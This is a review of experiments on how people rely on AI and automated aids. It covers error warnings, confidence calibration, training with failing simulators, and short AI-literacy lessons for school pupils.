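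People seem to start out trusting language models more than human advisors. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 people recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback after each question. When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, participants sided with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisors 50% of the time. On the last question, 90% sided with GPT-5 if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

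Mistakes reduced the AI's influence much more than a person's, as in the forecasting studies. But GPT-5 with a mixed record was still at least as persuasive as a human with a mixed record. The drop was also sensible, because turning away from an AI is a mistake only if the alternative is worse, and an advisor who is right half the time on two-option questions does no better than chance.

A more recent study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people used a generative AI less when they saw it fail more. Its 577 participants saw failures in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Failures on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones.

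### Accuracy framed as risk

A developer who can't give users feedback can still tell them how often the AI fails. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested different ways of doing so. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI labelled each of the first 60 pictures, and it was wrong on all ten that had one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. They got no feedback on the AI in either phase.

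In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix of colours on which the AI failed.

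| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The framing result is weaker than it looks, because "20% wrong" did significantly better than no information only in the second half of the pictures with the AI, and it did not differ significantly from "80% correct". The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it hardly helped while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, unwarned people differed significantly from people who had never used it and warned people did not, but the difference between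 warned and unwarned people was not significant.

Other studies also disagree about the effect of framing. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" had different effects on the use of a detection aid. They also cite work by Kim and Song in which both framings lowered people's acceptance of an AI's advice, with no difference between them.

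The warnings did little harm to people's use of correct advice, but this task couldn't have shown much harm because most samples were easy to classify without the AI. The exception was the reverse mix of colours, on which the AI was right. In the third experiment, people working alone misclassified it 13% of the time, compared with 3% for people with the AI and 5% for people with the AI and a warning. On most of the pictures, a warning that made people ignore the AI altogether would still have looked like a success, but it would do more harm in a task that people can't do alone.

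Knowing how often an AI fails also didn't stop people from following it when it failed. In the first experiment, people without any accuracy information estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, the closest of any group to the true 17%, yet they copied its mistakes most often. People who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The AI's errors all fell on one mix of colours, and neither message identified that mix.

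A theoretical model in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) implies that, unlike a stated error rate, the usual notice that an assistant can make mistakes has a small effect, which fades as users see the assistant being right. The unreliable effect of the general warning fits this, but Vicente and Matute's experiments did not directly compare a general warning with a stated rate.

### Showing people their own record

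To decide when to rely on an AI that is right 80% of the time, people also need to know how often they are right themselves. There is little evidence so far that showing both scores side by side helps, though it should. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice. People liked seeing comparisons of past performance, but their reliance did not become better calibrated, and they probably followed the AI more even when it was wrong. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think did improve the match between reliance and accuracy.

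Two overall scores might have this effect because a person who sees that they are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% has a reason to defer in every case, including those where the AI is wrong. Separate scores for each kind of case would be more informative, since the person may be better than the AI on some of them. The next group of experiments uses people's own results to correct how sure they feel about each answer.

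### Learning the task instead of the AI

Outcome feedback might also improve people's decisions by making them better at the task, without teaching them anything about the AI. Bansal and colleagues ruled this out by making the task impossible to learn. In most other settings the two kinds of learning happen together. Researchers can separate them by checking whether the answers people give before seeing the AI's advice improve. If they do, people have learned the task, and if only the choice to accept or reject the advice improves, they have learned about the AI.

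*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used an AI's predictions as feedback to train people to judge how likely it was that a picture showed a blast, an immature blood cell. At first, people saw the right answer after each picture and a summary of their chance of winning a bonus after every 50. Then the AI's prediction replaced the right answer, and people knew only that the AI was about 94% accurate. People's own probability judgements improved even though the AI's stated probabilities were off, so feedback doesn't have to be perfect to teach a skill.

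But imperfect feedback can pass on the AI's faults. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, after the faulty AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples on which it had failed, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. They had apparently learned part of the task from the AI, including its error. *Verification Learning Theory* adds that novices may gain little from seeing an assistant's mistakes unless someone explains them. Explaining each answer could therefore teach more than only marking it right or wrong.

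### Instant and certain answers

The experiments that gave people outcome feedback did so immediately, after every case and without errors. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. Jones and colleagues add that it can be ambiguous, since a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice.

These experiments compare complete feedback with none, but most users get partial feedback. None tested whether people who get feedback only on the easy questions carry the resulting trust over to the hard ones.

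## Online experiments: correcting people's confidence in themselves

Many people misjudge how likely they are to be right without an AI's help. Several experiments have tried to correct this, mostly by showing people their own mistakes or making them think harder about how sure they are.

### Two estimates

Suppose a clerk checks 100 insurance claims for fraud with an AI's help. The AI judges 80% of them correctly and the clerk 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 44 claims. The AI is right on 32 of those, so the clerk would do best to follow it every time.

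The clerk knows the AI's accuracy exactly but believes her own is 90%. If she were right about that, she and the AI would disagree on only 26 claims and she would be right on 18 of them, so she keeps her own answers. She gets 60 claims right instead of the 80 she would get by following the AI. Her only warning is that they disagree much more often than they would if she were 90% accurate.

People's overconfidence in themselves does harm only if it leads them to choose wrongly between their own judgment and the AI's. If the AI were right on 95% of claims, the same clerk would defer to it, and the overconfidence would do no harm.

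People who know which of their own answers are reliable can do even better. Suppose a colleague is right on 90% of the claims in half the pile and guesses on the rest. If she keeps her own answers on the first half and takes the AI's on the second, she gets 85 right, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI. She doesn't need to know where the AI tends to make mistakes, but she has to feel sure about the claims she judges well.

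### A tutorial on people's own mistakes

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. They gave 249 crowd workers logic questions, each with a short paragraph and four possible answers. The workers answered each question, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They did six questions, then four, then another six, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

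Half of the participants got a tutorial during the middle four questions. After each question they saw the right answer, and if they had answered incorrectly, they also read a manually written explanation of why the right answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. The AI was wrong on two of the four. Some people in each half also saw the phrases that had most influenced the AI, which made no detectable difference.

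In the first set, 101 people overrated themselves. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their own score accurately. Their final accuracy was lower (45% vs. 61%), and they accepted the AI's advice less often when it would have corrected them (RAIR of 0.27 vs. 0.58).

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups, though it looks like the clerk's mistake. They counted people as overrating themselves if their estimate exceeded their actual score, so anyone who scored low, whether from turning down good advice or from bad luck, was more likely to end up in this group. These people also weren't simply stubborn, since they kept their answer only 27% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

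The tutorial seemed to help people judge their own performance more accurately. Among the 87 people who took it and had misjudged their first score, the average error in their score estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance on the AI changed in opposite directions, depending on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their first score.

| Measure | Underrated themselves: before | After | Overrated themselves: before | After |
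|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to the AI after disagreeing | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The 50 people who had overrated themselves improved on both reliance ratios, but none of their gains met the stricter threshold set to account for testing several hypotheses (*p* < 0.0125). The 37 who had underrated themselves got worse, and their declines did meet that threshold. Overall, He and colleagues found no significant difference on the second set of questions between people who had the tutorial and people who didn't. Ratings of trust in the AI hardly changed, from 2.996 to 3.016 on a five-point scale.

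### Why some people got worse

Learning how accurate they really are shouldn't hurt people who act on it sensibly. If someone who is right 60% of the time thinks they are right only 50% of the time, learning the truth gives them no reason to stop following an AI that is right two thirds of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the people who had underrated themselves overcorrected and came to think they were better than the AI. They also suggest that these people lost respect for the AI after seeing it make mistakes, an effect known from forecasting studies as algorithm aversion.

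Overall, people switched to the AI's answer as often as before, but they did so much more often when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Neither explanation fits this, since both predict that people would keep their own answers more often. Extra skill from the tutorial can't explain the decline either, because it should have raised their scores.

Chance explains more of the pattern. Participants averaged 57% correct, and someone with that average will get two or fewer questions out of six right about 22% of the time, and five or six right about 19% of the time. People with a lucky first score were more likely to have underestimated it, and those with an unlucky one to have overestimated it. Both groups' scores would move back towards the average on a new set of questions even without a tutorial, and after the tutorial they were 55% and 51%. The ratios are even noisier, since nobody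 saw more than two pieces of wrong advice in a set.

The same drift could account for some of the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis left out everyone who had judged their first score correctly, whose self-assessment could only get worse. He and colleagues also report that, among people who had overrated themselves, the change in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the gain in accuracy. But they calculated self-assessment by subtracting the actual score from the estimate, so a better score changes both self-assessment and accuracy.

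Half the participants had no tutorial, so the existing data are enough to test this. If those in that half who had underrated themselves declined just as much, the tutorial didn't cause the harm.

### Confidence in each answer

People can't tell which answers to keep from an estimate for a whole set of questions. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people how sure they were of each answer. In three online experiments, participants read a few facts about someone, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence on a scale from 50%, a guess, to 100%.

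The researchers measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a person's answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ over bins of [share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|]

Suppose someone gives 20 answers. They are 90% sure of ten and get seven right, and 60% sure of the other ten and get six right. Their confidence is 20 points too high on the first ten and matches their accuracy on the rest, so their expected calibration error (ECE) is 10 points. Lower is better, but a low ECE isn't enough to help people decide when to rely on the AI. Someone who says "65%" every time and gets 13 of 20 right has an ECE of zero, but they can't use their confidence to choose which questions to hand to the AI.

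In the first experiment, 94 people worked with an AI, and those with a higher ECE made more errors both when the AI was right and when it was wrong (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34). This doesn't show that poor self-knowledge caused the errors. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right and over-reliance if it was wrong, so people who were bad at the task would score worse on both. If they were also overconfident, their ECE would be higher too.

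### Three ways to correct confidence

The second experiment had no AI. It compared three methods with a control group, 241 people in all.

- **Think the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, people named the facts that might favour the other answer, and the most likely reason they could be wrong.
- **Bet.** People started with 200 coins and could stake up to ten on each prediction. The coins converted to a bonus at 200 to the dollar, so the largest stake was worth five cents.
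- **Feedback.** In a practice session of 20 predictions, people saw the right answer after each one and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They got no feedback in the test that followed.

All three methods raised accuracy, but only feedback and thinking of the opposite lowered the ECE. People who had to think of the opposite found the task more complex and mentally demanding, which might be acceptable for a medical decision but not for hundreds of quick ones. The control group had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet rated its confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups did, so people who need this correction may not notice.

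The third experiment tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its own confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the practice session and 60 did not. Afterwards, the practised group's confidence was better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was also higher.

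Siding with the more confident party reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness but increased them when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Such mismatches are common even with a well-calibrated AI. In the test, the AI was right on six of the ten predictions it was hesitant about and wrong on one of the ten it was confident about, so its confidence did not match its correctness in seven of 20 cases.

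### Self-knowledge or practice?

The practised group was more accurate before seeing any advice. Its members were right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the AI, and the AI's advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. They had seen 20 more cases with the right answers than the control group, so they may have learned more about who earns what. More skill would also reduce what Ma and colleagues called under-reliance, since someone who already has the right answer doesn't need to accept it from the AI.

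Accuracy on the cases where people first disagreed with the AI depends less on their own skill, and it didn't differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback improves calibration and accuracy, but weak evidence that better self-knowledge improves reliance.

Practice can't fully explain these results, however, because people in the second experiment who thought of the opposite or placed bets did better than the control group without ever learning any right answers. Ma and colleagues think the methods made people consider each case more carefully.

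Loss of respect for the AI probably doesn't explain this result, because the practice session showed no AI mistakes. People who had practiced switched to the AI's answer about as often as people who hadn't. A cleaner test of self-knowledge would give everyone the same 20 cases with the right answers, but show only half the participants how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

### Judging oneself while using a language model

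A chatbot makes self-assessment harder, because the person sees a polished joint answer and may not know how much of it was their own work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. A large earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5.

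The second study is a better test of whether AI inflates people's view of themselves, as that comparison might suggest, because it included its own group without AI and offered both groups a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group in the second study (452 people) | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

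ChatGPT raised scores by more than three and a half points, but people overestimated themselves just as much with it as without it. Their confidence in single answers was also about as informative in both groups. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than the second study supports.

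Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves far more than the strongest, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts. This pattern was much weaker with ChatGPT, which also brought people's scores closer together, so there were smaller differences in ability for them to misjudge.

People overrated the AI as well as themselves. After the first study, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems and that they would have solved 11.6 without it. ChatGPT actually averaged 13.7. Someone with those beliefs has good reason to copy the AI's answers, and 145 of the 246 participants described doing roughly that. Correcting only their confidence in themselves would not have fixed the larger error, their overestimate of the AI. Newer models would probably solve more of these problems, so the same guess about the AI would be much closer to the truth.

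Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested what happens when AI is taken away. They gave 132 people logic puzzles, first without help, then with an optional AI that revealed part of the solution, and then without help again. The weaker participants rated their ability higher when AI was available. People who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for similar people who had not used AI. Light users did no worse than people who had used none. Participants chose how much help to take, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways. The data also don't show that inflated self-ratings led to the heavy use.

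In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) studied 704 people practising fractions with a language model. Between exercises, some participants, chosen at random, saw how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer, and raised the odds of a right answer on a later unaided test by about 50%. Offering extra points for doing more of the work themselves had no detectable effect. Feedback on people's own behaviour can therefore change how much they rely on an AI, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps them spot wrong advice.

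Stronger claims about AI and self-knowledge come from papers that report no new experiments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) proposes "metacognitive decoupling", in which AI improves people's output faster than their understanding, and people judge their ability by their output. The idea fits Wu and colleagues' weaker participants. It also predicts that the match between confidence and competence will stagnate or get worse. The main evidence is the work by Fernandes and colleagues, but their second study found much the same mismatch with and without AI.

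Two reviews differ on whether AI use helps or harms people's self-assessment. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes people's self-monitoring and the calibration of their confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that AI tools can reduce people's overconfidence but sometimes make their self-assessments less precise. The first review set out to collect harms, so it was less likely to include evidence of benefits.

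Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. If this is common, the two estimates in the clerk's example aren't independent, and a confident AI may make people more confident in themselves as well as in the AI.

### What a designer would need to know about each user

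People who overrate themselves need a different message from people who underrate themselves. To choose the right one, a designer needs to know the user's accuracy without the AI, ideally for each kind of case, and the user's confidence in each answer. Users have to state their confidence before they see the AI's advice, or the advice may influence it.

Measuring these figures takes many cases. If a user is right 70% of the time, a test of 20 cases could easily show anything from 50% to 90%. Estimating the figure to within five points takes about 320 cases with known answers, which few workplaces have for each employee. A designer who sorted users after six questions, as in the logic experiment, would often give someone the wrong lesson.

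Ma and colleagues recommend making sure that the AI's stated confidence is well calibrated before correcting users' confidence in themselves, since people with better-calibrated self-confidence are more likely to follow the AI when its stated confidence is high. They also suggest testing how much users enjoy effortful thinking, and using the more demanding methods only with those who do.

Any such profile also goes out of date. Ma and colleagues' participants became more accurate during the exercise meant to correct their confidence, so an accuracy score measured at the start would have been too low by the end. An employee who hands most of the work to an AI may become less accurate, and would need a new test without the AI to find out.

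## Simulator experiments: practising with automation that fails

Most of the lessons described so far took minutes. In the older experiments that introduced the idea of training people with a machine that fails, volunteers spent hours or days learning to supervise a simulated spacecraft or aircraft. The researchers wanted to know why operators stop checking machines that usually work, and whether experiencing a few failures in training would keep them checking.

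### Missed alarms and wrong advice

An automated aid in a control room or cockpit often raises an alarm when something goes wrong and also diagnoses the problem or recommends a response. Psychologists call it an omission error when the aid stays silent during a fault and the operator misses it, and a commission error when the operator acts on a wrong diagnosis from the aid.

Failing to notice a missed alarm and accepting a wrong diagnosis are both over-reliance, but preventing them takes different habits. An operator has to check the instruments even when everything seems fine to catch a missed alarm, and compare them with the diagnosis after an alarm to catch a wrong one.

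In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flying task. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

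They still missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid, and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Believing that an aid often fails evidently isn't enough to make people check a particular instruction. The steering needed almost constant attention, which may be part of the reason.

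Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (88.7) than students without it (83.7), because its correct prompts helped more than its failures hurt.

### Practice with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested practice with failing automation on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range until a fault, such as a leaking valve, upset it. A diagnostic aid then sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for fixing it. Operators had to click to see the readings needed to check a diagnosis, so the log showed which readings each person had viewed.

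The 24 engineering students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults themselves. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

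Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The results below exclude one student who didn't follow the procedure.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
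| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after an alarm | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed alarms made students watch the system more closely between alarms, and most of them caught the first fault that the aid missed. Most of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, but they did almost as well as the others on the second one, probably because they had learned from the first miss.

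None of this carried over to the diagnoses, which both groups checked equally thoroughly. About three quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. By then, even the warning-only group had experienced two missed alarms during the test, so all the students had some reason to doubt the aid. But with only 23 students, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse experiment, reported by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in 2006, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Afterwards, these students checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they watched no more closely between alarms. In a later experiment with 45 people, training with missed alarms also gave little protection against wrong diagnoses. A week after three and a half hours of training, people still relied far too heavily on the aid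 when it misdiagnosed a fault.

This separation is partly a sign of good learning. Lee and See call it functional specificity, when people trust each part of a system according to how well that part works. In the 2008 experiment, every diagnosis during practice was right, so students who came to doubt the alarm but not the diagnoses had drawn the correct conclusion from what they saw. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include a failure of every function.

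An aid may also be less reliable in certain types of situation. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, studied air traffic controllers with a tool for detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Masalonis reasoned that training might correct inappropriate trust when reliability varies this predictably. A controller who knows about this weakness can concentrate on checking the tool when aircraft leave their planned routes.

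### Practice with wrong advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis protects people against the next. In the study, 88 engineering students used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation, in which the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. All the students had passed a test of finding faults without the aid, and the researchers had told them to cross-check every diagnosis.

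For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

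A single early failure cut the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. This is the best evidence from these simulators that practice with wrong advice reduces over-reliance, but the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the early-failure group had accepted the diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

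The researchers also tracked trust and checking in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses. After the early failure, students' trust ratings fell sharply and recovered slowly as the aid kept getting diagnoses right. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the aid.

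It is less clear that the extra checking prevented errors. In the two groups where the researchers tracked checking, two students who had seen an early failure accepted the last wrong diagnosis, compared with three who had not seen one. Nearly all the benefit came from the groups that had seen only five correct diagnoses. The protection may have faded during the longer session, or the difference may be due to chance, since each group had only 22 people.

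### Checking without noticing

More checking does not always stop people from accepting wrong advice, because they can look at the evidence without taking it in. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 56 students worked on the spacecraft task, some of them without an aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but the other 11 had.

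The time students spent on each reading suggests why. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings didn't fit it. Those who saw some or all of the contradictory readings and still accepted the diagnosis spent no longer on these readings than when the aid was right. They seem to have kept checking without paying attention to the results, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

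The researchers tested this in the 88-person experiment by stopping the simulation after the last decision and asking students what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the necessary readings but couldn't report them correctly, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Among the 77 who caught the error, only four couldn't recall all the readings.

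Students answered the questions after making the decision, so some may have misremembered a reading to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The timing data from the earlier experiment don't depend on memory, and they support the same explanation.

Thorough checking still matters. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a trainer who counted only clicks would have judged 11 of the 18 students in the earlier experiment fully careful. A better exercise might be for trainees to state what a reading should be if the diagnosis is right, and only then open it. Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

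People also check less when checking takes more work. Students in the earlier experiment opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, and made almost all the necessary checks when the faults were simple or moderately complex. They checked less on the most complex faults, where they had to adjust the controls and watch the effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs checked least on these faults, and they mostly skipped the adjustments.

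### Telling people about failures

In the simulator experiments described so far, people who had only heard that the aid could fail often over-relied on it anyway. Fuller training can help more. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews under different instructions. Training about automation bias, the tendency to let an aid replace one's own search for information, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

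Instruction therefore helped with wrong advice but not with missed alarms, while practice with missed alarms helped people notice faults but not wrong diagnoses. This is possibly because a recommendation on the screen can remind people of the lesson, whereas a missed alarm gives them no cue. People may need experience to form the habit of checking when nothing seems wrong. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and no experiment here compared both kinds of training on both kinds of error.

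Practising with a machine that is simply unreliable may achieve little. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with a system that let them choose among six levels of automation and worked reliably either all or half of the time. The training had no strong effect on their performance or complacency in a later test. Like the crowd workers who debugged a review classifier, those who trained with the unreliable system may have learned that it fails without learning where to look for failures.

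### Taking over

After an operator catches a failure, someone has to do the work without the aid. Manzey and colleagues had students manage faults by hand before and after working with their aids. Students whose aid only diagnosed faults, or also listed the steps, became better at stabilising the system by hand, as did a group that never had an aid. Students whose aid carried out the steps did not improve. The students' ability to diagnose faults themselves did not decline.

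Practice with failures would therefore be incomplete if it ended when the trainee spotted the error. An operator who recognises a wrong diagnosis may still be slow or clumsy at the repair if the aid has been doing repairs for months.

### From control rooms to chatbots

Simulators allow long practice, and their logs record checking, so researchers don't have to rely on self-reports. The participants also had other tasks competing for their attention, as operators do at work. But the groups were small, and most participants were students who spent a few hours or days on the task. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of automation develop over months and years in real work, and that it is hard to know how compressing them into hours changes their strength.

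The spacecraft aid was also much easier to check than a modern language model. The newer version of the simulation had only nine possible malfunctions, and two to four instrument readings were enough to identify most of them. The readings clearly contradicted every wrong diagnosis, so a wary student could check them to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for a market forecast has no such readings to check, so practising with an aid that fails may teach them only general wariness.

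A general-purpose assistant also does much more than raise alarms and offer diagnoses. It may summarise a contract, calculate a tax bill and find a legal precedent. If people's doubts stay specific to the function that failed, as they did in the simulators, practice with a wrong calculation may not make them check whether the precedent exists. A summary that omits an important clause resembles a missed alarm, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look for it, and the surest way to find it is to read the contract.

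These experiments also provide little evidence about under-reliance, because Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues counted the wrong diagnoses that students accepted but not the correct ones they rejected. Rejecting a correct diagnosis may matter little when a few clicks can settle the question, but it matters more when checking is slow or inconclusive, as it often is for physicians weighing a chatbot's advice.

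## Experiments with students and lay users: general lessons on how AI fails

No training can cover every way a general-purpose chatbot might fail, so teachers can give general lessons on how language models produce text, what kinds of mistakes they make and how to check their answers. The need for such lessons is growing as countries including Estonia and South Korea plan to bring AI into public education. A general lesson applies to any chatbot and is easy to give, but learners must still work out for themselves which answers to doubt.

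### A short text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read a text about ChatGPT, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. It explained that the chatbot works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and described typical mistakes, with screenshots of invented facts and failed logic problems. The other 17 read only the opening part, on what ChatGPT is useful for.

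The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles written for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, which was wrong for four of the puzzles. Pupils decided whether to use the answer, and those who rejected it chose from four other answers.

| Measure | Opening part only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
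| Made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but with only 36 pupils, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The researchers would have needed about 500 pupils to reliably detect a true difference of 7 points. The rise in under-reliance was significant, though its true size could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

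Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils averse to ChatGPT in general, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. Over-reliance may in fact have fallen, since pupils who read the full text accepted fewer wrong answers, but the difference was too small to confirm in such a small sample. In signal detection terms, bias (*c*) rose from about −0.51 to −0.15 and discrimination (*d*′) fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. These are rough figures based on group averages, but they look more like general wariness than better judgement.

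The text may explain why. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic. All eight puzzles were of that kind, so pupils who believed the warning had reason to doubt every answer but no way to tell which were wrong. The text also advised asking the same question several times and asking for the reasoning, which is impossible with a screenshot. The warning is now dated, because current models are far more reliable on school puzzles than GPT-4o was.

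The pupils also had trouble solving the puzzles themselves. When they rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, little better than guessing among four options. Taking more time didn't clearly help, since pupils who thought for longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

### A workshop in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models work and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then practised in small groups. For each exercise they got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

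Two days later, these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. None had come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. The researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils.

| Measure | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted weak prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
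| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
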